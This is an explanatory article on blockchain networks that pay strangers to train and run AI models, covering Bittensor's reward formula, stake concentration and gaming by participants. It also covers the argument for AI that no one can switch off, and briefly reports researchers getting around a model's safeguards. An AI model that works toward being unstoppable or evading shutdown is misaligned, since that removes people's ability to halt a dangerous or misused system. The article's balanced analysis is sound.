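# Blockchain AI networks designed to resist shutdown and censorship

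## What blockchain AI networks are

Blockchain AI networks are computer systems that pay participants in cryptocurrency to train AI models, run them for users, or supply the processors that both jobs need. In principle, anyone with suitable hardware can connect it and earn. Several of these networks also aim to prevent any company, government or founder from shutting them down. Bittensor, which went live in 2021, is the largest.

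People disagree about whether that aim is a good one. Supporters want AI that a handful of companies cannot withhold or censor. Critics say these networks would remove a safeguard, the ability to halt a dangerous model. Others doubt that the dispute matters much yet, because the networks are small or a few insiders still control them. Judging between these views requires some technical terms, most of which come from Bitcoin.

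### The Bitcoin model

Bitcoin, which started in 2009, keeps a ledger of who owns what without relying on a bank to maintain it honestly. The ledger is a *blockchain*, a shared record that many computers keep, each with its own copy and each applying the same rules. New payments join the record in batches called "blocks". In Bitcoin mining, computers compete to add the next block by finding a number that solves a mathematical puzzle. Finding the number takes an enormous amount of trial and error, but other computers can check it in a fraction of a second. Whoever finds it first adds the block and collects newly created bitcoin, along with fees from users.

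The payment gives strangers a reason to keep the system running, although no company employs them. Any of them can do the job, so none is essential. The others carry on if one miner switches off, and if a miner refuses to include a user's payment, another can put it in the next block.

A *token* is a tradable unit that a blockchain issues, such as bitcoin, and *emissions* are new tokens that a network pays to participants on a schedule. A system is *permissionless* if anyone who follows its rules can take part without asking. Entry is *whitelisted* if someone must approve newcomers first. *Block producers* are the computers that add blocks. In Bitcoin they compete with computing power, but many later blockchains rely on *stake* instead. Stake is the tokens that people commit to a participant, and it gives that participant more weight in decisions and a larger share of the rewards. Some blockchains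 also hold *smart contracts*, which are programs that the blockchain's computers run exactly as written whenever someone triggers them.

### What changes when the work is machine learning

Bitcoin's puzzles have no use outside Bitcoin, but they are very easy to check. With machine learning it is the other way round.

Suppose a network pays a stranger to answer questions with a large language model. The stranger could save money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as the larger model's. The network could check by putting the same question to the same model on another computer, but requiring an exact match would reject honest workers. Graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) add numbers in varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow as the calculation passes through the model. Gensyn, a company that builds software for such networks,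 warns in its documentation that two common Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, will produce different outputs. Gensyn's software forces the arithmetic into a fixed order so that every supported chip gives the same result to the last bit.

Training is even harder to check. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the design document for a network called Psyche, proposes giving the same work to more than one computer and checking whether the results are close enough. The allowed difference must be large enough to avoid rejecting honest participants but small enough to stop an attacker from changing the model slightly at every step. The company called a practical version of this an open problem. Bittensor instead pays some participants to score the work of others, under rules that vary by type of work.

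None of this strictly requires a blockchain. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) lists Hivemind and Petals among the volunteer systems that already train or run models on ordinary computers connected over the internet. A blockchain can add payment, a public record of who contributed what and, in some designs, a coordinator that no single company hosts.

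### Training, inference and processor rental

The networks offer three services, and a claim that holds for one of them often fails for another.

To train a model, many processors work together, often for weeks, adjusting billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the model predicts text well. The processors have to keep exchanging results, so companies normally put them in one building. The trained model is a set of files. If the developer publishes them, the model has *open weights*, and anyone with enough hardware can run it, with or without the network that trained it.

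Running a finished model for users is called *inference*. A request rarely needs more than one machine or a small group, and machines serving different users have little reason to coordinate. Inference is therefore easier than training to spread across strangers' computers. Toth and Oprisa tested the two separately. For inference, they passed data through a model configured with 75.8 billion parameters across three machines on the public internet. Their main training result came from a 12-layer model and a single collection of text.

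Processor rental is the simplest of these businesses. On marketplaces such as io.net and Akash, owners of idle GPUs rent them to customers, who run their own software. A marketplace can grow large without training a model of its own.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish "distributed" from "decentralized" training by who is in charge, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In *distributed training*, a central organization coordinates the work across several distant sites. Large AI companies do this partly because a single site may not supply enough electricity; OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5, and Google did so for Gemini 1.5. In *decentralized training*, community members contribute the computers and no central body coordinates them. Both rely on the same family of methods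 for cutting the traffic between sites, often by a factor of as much as 500.

A government that wanted to halt a distributed run could go to the company in charge, but a truly decentralized run would have no such company.

Few projects fit the second definition neatly, because they can remain centralized in two ways. The computers may all synchronize their copies of the model through a single server, or one organization may assign the tasks, monitor the machines and manage the resources, even if data flows directly between participants. Kryś and colleagues' example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with many contributors in many places. But they found in July 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralized, so "decentralized" is best read as a matter of degree.

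Many people are willing to lend their computers to a shared project. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, gathered about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Kryś and colleagues cite it as a rough guide to how much computing power volunteers might assemble, but caution that training AI is a very different workload.

### The main networks

Bittensor is the blockchain AI network that most closely resembles Bitcoin. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019 with Ala Shaabana. As Weiss (2025) explains in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*, computers on the network compete to do AI computations instead of processing payments, and they earn Bittensor's token, TAO. Like Bitcoin's, the money supply is capped at 21 million tokens and subject to halving. On December 15, 2025, daily emissions fell from 7,200 TAO to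 3,600. Bittensor adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day, so emissions per block fell from one TAO to half a TAO.

By 2026 Bittensor had 128 *subnets*, separate markets that each pay for one kind of work under their owner's rules. Within a subnet, *miners* do the work and *validators* score it. Many blockchains also call their block producers validators. Bittensor's *Glossary* distinguishes a "blockchain validator", which helps maintain the ledger for the whole network, from a "subnet validator", which judges miners inside one subnet. In discussions of Bittensor, "validator" alone usually means a subnet validator, and "block producer" is a clearer name for a blockchain validator.

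Anyone can become a Bittensor miner for a fee. According to OnFinality's *How to Mine TAO on Bittensor*, which the company updated in August 2026, a new miner creates a wallet, obtains some TAO and registers on a subnet. Subnets drop poor performers to make room for newcomers, after a grace period that lasts about 13.7 hours by default. The token was still trading in November 2026, when Brooks (2026) reported in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* that it had lost a tenth of its value in a day.

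The other four networks, unlike Bitcoin, were built by venture-funded companies. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has about 10 billion parameters. Its successor, INTELLECT-2, is a reasoning model that the company refined on contributors' machines in 2025.

Nous Research puts the coordinator of a Psyche training run in a smart contract on Solana, an existing blockchain. The contract keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one stage to the next. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company described its runs as having "no human intermediary". That describes the coordination fairly, but it is less accurate about admission, since *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* set out a test network on which the company would screen the suppliers of computing power, with open entry to come later. Nous had not announced an official token when OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source,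 decentralized AI revolution* appeared, around 2025. The company has since turned its commercial attention to Hermes, its open-source AI agent. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reported in October that the new money would pay for a business version.

Pluralis ran the most closely documented public experiment. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. The paper calls the run permissionless, but newcomers had to pass through a gatekeeper program, the Authorizer, which checked their software, assigned them a part of the model and limited how fast they could join. According to Pluralis's *Contributor Join Flow*, each contributor also had to prove their identity with an access key from Hugging Face,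 a website for sharing models. Outsiders could join, but the run still depended on Pluralis. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the contributors' work, and *Agora* states that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

Gensyn has moved furthest from its starting point. It attracted attention with RL Swarm, a system in which computers across the internet improved models together. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) still described the system as live in May, but Gensyn's own documentation now lists it as a legacy product and states that no official swarms are running. Gensyn also has a blockchain, built as an extension of Ethereum, and a token. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, the blockchain launched on April 22, 2026 and the token on April 29. The company's current focus, according to Gensyn's *Overview*, is Delphi, a market for bets on future events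 in which AI models decide who has won. Its home page is now titled *machines that predict the future*. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reported that anyone could trade on Delphi at launch, but creating a market required an invitation.

| Network | What it does | Live token or chain | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Pays for many kinds of AI work through 128 subnets | Own chain and token (TAO), both live in 2026 | Open to miners who pay to register |
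| Prime Intellect | Trains models on contributors' machines (as of mid-2025) | No live token in mid-2025 | Open for INTELLECT-2 in 2025 |
| Psyche (Nous Research) | Trains models, with coordination on Solana | Uses Solana; no token of its own announced as of about 2025 | Whitelisted on the test network, with open entry planned |
| Agora (Pluralis) | Trains one model in pieces across many home computers | Coordinates training without a blockchain | Open, through a gatekeeper that Pluralis runs |
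| Gensyn | Runs a prediction market; shared training has stopped | Own chain and token, both live since April 2026 | Trading open; market creators whitelisted at launch |

Of the five, only Bittensor has a clear record, as of late 2026, of combining a live token, open entry and continuing payment for machine-learning work. Most of the evidence on whether anyone can stop such a network therefore has to come from Bittensor.

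### Censorship and shutdown

Nous Research describes Psyche as "censorship-resistant". A system resists censorship if no one can block a particular user or output. This is easy to confuse with shutdown resistance, which means that no one can halt the whole system.

A network can resist censorship without resisting shutdown, or the reverse. If a network's rules treat every request alike but its founders hold a key that pauses the entire blockchain, the founders can cut off everyone at once but can't single anyone out. If a network runs on thousands of independent machines whose owners nearly all refuse the same kind of request, nobody can halt it, but some users still get no answer. Censorship can also happen in the ledger itself. Bittensor warns in its glossary that people can profit from reordering transactions in a block or leaving some out. They can do this without having the power to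 stop the chain.

Surviving breakdowns is a separate property, and a network that can lose any one volunteer without harm can still depend completely on one company. Nodes left the Agora run 607 times, and training continued because other machines held copies of the same part of the model, but the run still needed the company Pluralis.

Kryś and colleagues use the word *shutdownability* for the option to halt a model's training or use if the model proves misaligned or people misuse it. Halting training and halting use are separate problems, because stopping a training run does not affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

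## How a token pays strangers for machine learning

A network that pays strangers has to avoid paying those who only pretend to work. Some networks can check the work mechanically. Filecoin, for example, pays people to store files and uses cryptographic proofs to check that they still have them. *Yuma Consensus*, the documentation page for Bittensor's main payment rule, explains that generated text and images are harder to check because their quality is partly a matter of opinion and there is too much output for people to review by hand. Validators also test miners on different tasks, so even honest validators disagree, which makes it harder to detect dishonest ones who favor their friends.

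Bittensor has several validators test samples of a miner's work, since the network would pay for everything twice if a validator repeated all of it. The network combines the validators' scores, counting those with more stake more heavily, and pays both miners and validators according to the result.

Each subnet can have up to 256 miners and validators. The standard split of a subnet's rewards is 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Validators share their part with people who stake tokens on them. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to choose a different split since October 2026, but miners must get at least 33% and the owner at most 33%.

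### Yuma Consensus

Yuma Consensus is the formula that turns validators' scores into payments. The blockchain runs it separately for each subnet, by default every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. As Bittensor's *Emissions* explains, only the validators with the most stake take part, up to 128 of them by default. Each one scores the miners, and the chain rescales those scores so that they add up to 1. (Bittensor calls the scores "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights inside an AI model.) The calculation for miners then has four steps:

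1. For each miner, the chain sets a cap. This is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake either gave or exceeded.
2. The chain cuts any score above the cap down to the cap, which Bittensor calls *clipping*. Lower scores stay as they are.
3. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results for each miner.
4. It divides each miner's total by the total for all miners. The result is that miner's share of the miners' rewards.

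*Yuma Consensus*, a Learn Bittensor guide updated in August 2026, gives the same formula. Bittensor's glossary conflicts with both, because it describes cutting low scores to zero.

Suppose that three validators, X, Y and Z, score three miners, A, B and C:

| | Share of stake | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator X's scores | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Validator Y's scores | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
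| Validator Z's scores | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share of miners' rewards | | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0% |

Miner A's cap is 0.5 because X and Y, which together hold 75% of the stake, both gave A at least 0.5. Only X gave A as much as 0.6, and X holds less than half of the stake. B's cap is 0.4 for the same reason. Only Z scored C above zero, and Z's 25% of the stake is too little to raise C's cap above zero.

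After clipping, A's total is (0.40 × 0.5) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.375, and B's is (0.40 × 0.4) + (0.35 × 0.4) = 0.300. Dividing each by their sum, 0.675, gives A 55.6% and B 44.4%. Without the caps, C would have received 25% because of one validator's scores.

Clipping is often milder than this. In a Bittensor example with the same three stakes, Z gives a miner 0.7 and Y gives it 0.3. Z's score falls only to 0.3, because Y and Z together hold a majority of the stake and both gave the miner at least that much.

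Validators earn rewards through *bonds*, which record how much of each miner's support came from each validator. In the example, X supplied 0.200 of A's total of 0.375, or 53.3%, and the same fraction of B's. If the scores stay the same, X will end up with 53.3% of the validators' rewards and Y with 46.7%. Z gets nothing, because by default the chain calculates bonds from the clipped scores. Bonds change slowly because each new calculation counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%, so a validator who spots a good miner early earns more until the others catch up.

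Since validators earn more by agreeing with one another, a lazy validator can copy other validators' scores and skip the testing. Bittensor keeps new scores secret for a while, so a copier sees only old ones. This works best when miners' performance changes quickly, because if the ranking barely moves, old scores are almost as good as new ones.

### Majority stake and self-mining

Yuma Consensus protects whichever side has more stake, honest or not. Suppose Z's stake in the example rises to 55%, leaving X with 25% and Y with 20%, and nobody changes their scores. C's cap becomes 1, because a majority of the stake now supports the full score. The caps for A and B fall to zero, because X and Y together hold only 45%. C collects all the miners' rewards, and X and Y earn nothing for their honest work.

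Validator Z may well own miner C. In *self-mining*, a validator scores its own miner highly and collects both the validator's and the miner's share of the reward. The chain deletes any score that a participant gives itself, except the subnet owner's, but one person can run a validator and a miner from separate wallets. The wallets are anonymous, so self-mining is hard to count. According to Learn Bittensor, the network limits how often subnet owners can change their settings to stop them from pushing out the validators who serve the whole network and taking all the rewards.

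Colluders may not need a majority at the start, because their earnings add to their stake. Bittensor simulated this with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, and gave the honest side 60% of the stake. To keep its share of the stake from shrinking, the honest side had to supply 60% of the useful work when honest validators agreed perfectly, and 73% when their scores varied widely. Bittensor concludes that, when scores vary, a group with 40% of the stake could gradually gain a majority while doing about 30% of the useful work. Raising the threshold from half of the stake to 60% would make this worse, because an honest side with less than 60% would have no protection.

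In November 2026, Bittensor's release list described an alternative called Null Consensus as an upcoming option for subnets. Miners' rewards would follow the scores of the single validator with the most stake, so even an honest majority would lose the protection.

### Who holds the stake

Yuma Consensus is safer when many independent people hold the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how stake was distributed, using daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025, across all 64 subnets that existed at the time. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

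Most of these wallets belonged to miners, who don't need stake to earn rewards, so some concentration is expected. But the validators' stake was also concentrated. In the median subnet, the top 1% of validators held 66% of it.

The paper's subtitle asks whether Bittensor is the Bitcoin of decentralized AI. On this point, Bittensor compares poorly. To take over Bitcoin, an attacker needs more than half of its computing power, which means buying machines and electricity. In many Bittensor subnets, a few large token holders could take control just by agreeing to act together.

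Lui and Sun also argue that Bittensor rewards stake more than performance. The correlation between stake and pay was 0.80 to 0.95 among validators (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.50 to 0.80 among miners. The correlation between miners' performance and pay was only 0.10 to 0.30.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on concentration. The formula is designed to pay validators more if they have more stake. Miners' pay isn't calculated from their own stake, so the two may be linked because well-paid miners accumulate stake. The measure of miners' performance, "trust", is the fraction of a miner's support that remains after clipping. It is a poor guide to quality, because a bad miner that every validator gives the same low score has perfect trust but deserves little pay. Both authors work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company.

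Their data end on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor introduced separate tokens for its subnets. A validator's influence in a subnet now depends on its stake in that subnet's token plus 18% of its TAO stake on the network as a whole. More recent figures suggest that holdings are still concentrated. In *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar (2026) found that in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the tokens in circulation. Gaspar is a strategist at the cryptocurrency firm FalconX and discloses a financial interest in Bittensor's success.

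### Gauntlet: paying for useful training

Yuma Consensus combines validators' scores, but each subnet decides how its validators set them. For training, the best-documented method is Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They used it on Bittensor to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in a run that anyone could join.

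In each round, participants train their own copies of the model and upload *pseudo-gradients*, the changes that training made to those copies. To judge an update, a validator applies a scaled-down version of it to the shared model and measures how far the model's *loss* falls on a sample of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a larger fall means a more useful update. The validator doesn't have to repeat the training, and participants are free to improve on the standard method.

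Participants can download each other's updates, so one could submit a copy as their own work. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant a different portion of the data. The validator checks whether an update improves the model more on the assigned portion than on randomly chosen text, as an honestly trained update normally would. A copied update doesn't have this advantage, so the copier's score drifts toward zero over many rounds. The same test catches people who register several times and upload identical work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test for *Covenant-72B*, a much larger model.

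Results from a single round are noisy, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validators could compare only five participants at a time. Gauntlet therefore keeps a running ranking with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A participant's score is their OpenSkill rating multiplied by their record on the assigned-data test.

Validators also run quick checks on a larger group of participants, looking for late or badly formatted updates and copies of the model that are out of sync. Each failure cuts a participant's assigned-data record by a quarter, so four in a row leave less than a third of it.

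Gauntlet squares the scores before dividing the rewards, to discourage people from splitting their hardware across many weak entries. If someone could score 10 with one strong entry or 1 with each of ten weak ones, the strong entry would earn 100 units of reward and the ten weak ones would earn 10 in total.

A single very large update could still ruin the model, even if it came from a participant whose earlier work was good. In the first run, Gauntlet rescaled all updates to the same size before averaging them. For Covenant-72B, it scaled them relative to the median size. This limits the damage any one participant can do, but Lidin and colleagues warn that some malicious updates may escape detection and others may get through once before the sender's score falls.

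The first version also relied heavily on one validator. Only the 15 top-scoring participants contributed to the model in each round. The validator with the most stake supplied the list of those participants and told newcomers where to download the current model. The paper describes this reliance as a simplification that later versions could remove.

After 20,000 rounds, the model did about as well as one the researchers trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and they were within half a point on two more tests. Gauntlet had therefore led strangers to do useful training. The comparison is weaker evidence of efficiency, because the researchers could only estimate that the participants had processed 100 to 200 billion word fragments, against 120 billion for the conventional model.

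### From winner-takes-all to fixed pay

In Subnet 9, an earlier training market on Bittensor, each miner trained a whole model alone, and the best model won the reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that miners produced models of up to 14 billion parameters this way. But every miner needed enough hardware to hold an entire model, and miners hoarded their work because a rival who used a shared improvement could win the whole reward.

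IOTA, the replacement that Quinque and colleagues designed at the company Macrocosmos, has miners work together on one model, with each miner handling only some of its layers. Text passes forward through the layers to produce a prediction, then corrections pass backward through them. A miner earns a fixed credit for each backward pass it processes. The credit expires after a set time, so the miner has to keep working.

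To catch cheats, a validator picks a miner at random, repeats part of its work and checks that the results nearly match. Miners don't know when a validator is watching. This takes more computing than Gauntlet's test of usefulness, and a miner who found a better way to train would fail the check. Quinque and colleagues accept this limitation for now. They also designed a method called CLASP to estimate how much each miner improves the model, but left it out of the first release.

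Fixed pay removes the miners' reason to hoard, but it also requires more coordination because they now depend on one another. In IOTA, a central program called the orchestrator coordinates the miners by assigning the layers and determining when to merge their work.

### How Bittensor divides new TAO among subnets

Miners' earnings also depend on how much new TAO their subnet receives. Until February 2025, the 64 validators with the most stake together decided that amount. Bittensor then gave each subnet its own token. People buy the token with TAO from an automated pool that holds both currencies, and its price rises as they put in more TAO.

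Miners, validators and owners now earn the subnet's token, which they can sell to the pool for TAO. The network adds newly created TAO to the pools or uses it to buy subnet tokens from them. When a subnet receives more of this new TAO, its miners can sell their tokens for more TAO, though the subnet doesn't hand out more tokens.

The TAO halving of December 2025 therefore halved the new TAO that supports the subnet tokens' value, but did not change how many of those tokens miners earn. Each subnet token also has its own limit of 21 million and its own halvings, which do cut miners' rewards. Gaspar expects the first of these in 2027. Halvings depend on the number of tokens issued, so their dates are not fixed. The next TAO halving will come when 15.75 million TAO have been issued. About 11.2 million had been issued by August 2026, so at 3,600 new TAO a day the halving is unlikely before 2030.

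At first, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on the price of its token. TAO Daily's *dTAO Demystified* describes how a team could exploit this by pushing up the price, collecting TAO while the price stayed high, and delivering nothing. In late 2025 Bittensor began basing the share on net staking flows, the TAO that people put into a subnet minus the TAO they took out. Sources date the change to either November or December because it was gradual. It began in November and covered all new TAO by December, according to *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow* from Taostats, a site that tracks Bittensor data.

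The new rule could reward a subnet for not paying its miners. Miners often sell the tokens they earn. These sales take TAO out of the pool, which reduced the subnet's share under the flow rule. A subnet could avoid this by *burning* its miners' rewards, which means that its validators give their scores to the owner's account and the chain withholds the tokens. Gaspar reports that 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' rewards on April 16, 2026, and only 20 were burning none.

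More than half of Bittensor's subnets were therefore paying miners almost nothing through the blockchain, though validators and owners could still collect their shares. Some miners may have had other income, such as from the subnet's operator. Gaspar asks how miners were being compensated and whether Bittensor had been overpaying in the first place. The number of subnets is therefore a poor measure of how much machine-learning work the token buys.

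Bittensor ended the flow rule on June 23, 2026, according to Taostats' *How emission is determined*. It went back to basing each subnet's share of new TAO on prices, averaged over time to make brief manipulation harder, and added a penalty for burning miners' rewards. A subnet that burns half of those rewards now has its share cut in half before the chain rescales all the shares, and one that burns all of them normally gets no new TAO.

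Burning was still common a month later. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* counted 35 subnets that burned all of their miners' rewards on July 27 and 32 that burned only part of them. The April and July counts are not directly comparable, because a subnet that burned 99% would be among the 32 in July.

Also on July 27, Bittensor began to direct more new TAO to the most popular subnets. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) complains that even subnets that nobody used had been collecting a share. The chain now reduces small shares with this formula:

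fraction kept = 1 / (1 + (midpoint / share)³)

By default, the midpoint is now the 32nd-largest share. A subnet at the midpoint keeps half of its share, one at twice the midpoint keeps 89%, and one at half the midpoint keeps 11%. The chain then scales up the reduced shares so that it still hands out the full amount. Bittensor calculated from a snapshot of July prices that the top eight subnets would go from 32.8% of new TAO to 52.7%.

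These changes make it costly to leave miners unpaid and less profitable to sit idle, but they still use a token's price as a stand-in for the value of a subnet's work. Gaspar found that in early May 2026, the top 20 holders accounted for much of the week's trading in more than a third of the subnets. A few wealthy holders can therefore influence which work gets funded.

Owners can also collect without contributing by leaving their subnets. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that one owner left in April 2026 and continued to receive the owner's 18%. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, proposed letting people who commit their tokens to a subnet for a long time take it over. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) announced the change in July, but only for subnets more than a year old, so the owner of a newer one can still leave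 and keep collecting.

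## The case for AI that no one can switch off

A network that pays strangers to do machine learning needs many mechanisms that a company with its own data center does not. The people who build these networks think the added complexity is worthwhile, but they give different reasons, and not all of them want a system that nobody can stop.

### What the builders want

Bittensor's founders come closest to wanting AI that no one can switch off. Jacob Steeves, writing as Const in *Bittensor Paradigm*, promises AI services that are "unclosable". He draws on the example of Bitcoin, whose inventor, he says, designed a currency with nobody in charge because central power over money leads to corruption. Steeves thinks central control of AI is far more dangerous and calls it "the greatest risk to the human race". His remedy is *open ownership*. He says Bittensor gives away control, where open-source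 developers give away code, because anyone can own part of the network just as he does.

His co-founder, Ala Shaabana, makes a similar case in CoinShares' *Ala Shaabana (Bittensor)*, an interview published in January 2026. He recalls how OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days. He says people were scared that a handful of individuals could control artificial general intelligence, and many began to look for alternatives. Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography of Steeves, *Jacob Robert Steeves*, describes a more modest goal, AI that is "hard to coerce". A network could meet that goal and still have an off switch, as long as the switch was difficult to reach.

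Pluralis began with broader aims. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) wanted an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate AI, with guaranteed access for everyone. He left the effects on AI safety to later posts. By 2026, when Avraham and colleagues described the Agora run, Pluralis was emphasizing collective ownership and "economic sustainability". Contributors would own a share of the model in proportion to the computing they supplied and earn money when people used it.

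Gensyn's early case was mostly about cost. Its *GPT@home* warns that training has become too expensive for all but the largest companies, so other researchers cannot test their ideas at scale. A network of ordinary devices would bring prices down, and researchers could publish freely because they would not have to recover huge computing bills. Gensyn also worried about one or two companies controlling all the leading systems, but its remedy was more competition.

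Nous Research and Prime Intellect belong to a movement that, according to Kryś and colleagues, seeks wider access, open innovation and a counterweight to the largest computing companies. Its members hope to build open-source models that the public owns collectively and that rival the leading commercial products. Prime Intellect has also said it wants a fully decentralized training protocol. Nobody could halt a training run under such a protocol, whether or not that was the purpose.

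Most of these aims are compatible with an off switch, which must be removed only if the aim is a service that no one can close. One company can run a market for cheap GPUs, and a cooperative could share a model's profits among the people who trained it. Even an uncensored service only needs an operator, or enough independent operators, willing to answer users' requests.

### The argument in steps

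At its strongest, the argument for removing the switch runs as follows:

1. A few companies and governments control the most advanced AI.
2. Whoever can switch a model off can also deny it to particular people, change it without telling them, or monopolize its benefits.
3. Promises not to do these things are weaker than a design that makes them impossible.
4. Nobody should therefore have the power to switch it off.

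Pluralis provides the most detailed support for the early steps. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) expects training costs to exclude everyone except a handful of large companies and nation-states. Smaller rich countries would have to use models built by others, with little influence over how those models behave.

Long imagines that most schools adopt AI tutors built on a few base models, to show what control over a model allows. A tutor does no harm by explaining integration by parts, but students will also ask it whether oligopolies are bad, and the company that owns the model can shape the answer without disclosing how. Students used to form their views from many competing books and people. The governments of the countries where AI companies are based can also regulate these models, although most users live elsewhere and never chose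 those governments.

Long points out that OpenAI dropped an earlier promise to keep its models out of military use. Steeves makes the same point by comparison with Bitcoin. A central bank can promise to limit the money supply and later change its mind, but no official can decide to raise Bitcoin's cap.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Proponents' best example is a US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter received on June 12 ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign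 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as the makings of a cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests.

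The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organizations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. Anthropic's commitments to the government included reporting malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also said it would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

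Supporters of decentralized AI thought the episode clearly made their case. Jones (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, called it "the entire argument for decentralized AI" and noted that one related token rose about 30% within 12 hours of the news. A single letter, which gave no details of the security concern, had cut off users around the world within hours. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It had already used them to control chip sales to China, but Just Security found the breadth of this order unprecedented.

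The episode also supports the claim that promises are weak. An executive order issued on June 2 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for advanced models, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the government imposed it in practice ten days later. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress describes the result as licensing that is voluntary "in name only". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that the lesson for buyers abroad was not to build their future on American AI.

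There were also grounds to suspect favoritism. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber capabilities.

These events are good evidence that a government can cut off a leading model quickly and on disputed grounds, but much weaker evidence that blockchain networks could prevent this. No such network was running a model comparable to Fable 5, so nobody learned whether one could have kept it online. The jump in the token's price reflects only what traders expected. The order worked because the model ran on Anthropic's servers and its weights had never left them. If the weights had already been public, people could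 have kept running their copies without any token or blockchain.

The government's supporters can also cite the episode. In their account, someone reported a dangerous flaw, the model went offline, the company improved its safeguards, and the model returned 19 days after the order. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks said, the switch would have worked as intended. Anthropic's tests suggest that the flaw was less serious, although the company had an obvious interest in that finding.

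Even Anthropic, which had the most to lose, said in its statement on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards for using this power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, developers may lose their main products with little notice.

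### Benefits that governance researchers accept

Some AI governance researchers with no network to promote support parts of the case for decentralization. Kryś and colleagues see two possible benefits, though they take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall.

One argument for AI that no one can switch off is that it could limit concentrated power. If only a few providers offer advanced AI, individuals and whole countries could lose economic and political influence. Kryś and colleagues raise the possibility that cheap models owned jointly by many people might prevent this. That depends on the models being good enough for people to choose them over commercial ones.

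The other is access to private data. AI companies train mostly on public information, while far more data sits in private conversations, car sensors and security cameras. The owners are reluctant to hand it over, but *federated learning* lets them contribute to a model without doing so. Each owner's computer downloads the model, trains it on the data stored there, and sends back only the changes to the model. The developer combines the changes from many owners and sends out a new version. Hospitals or governments in different countries could train a model together without sharing their records.

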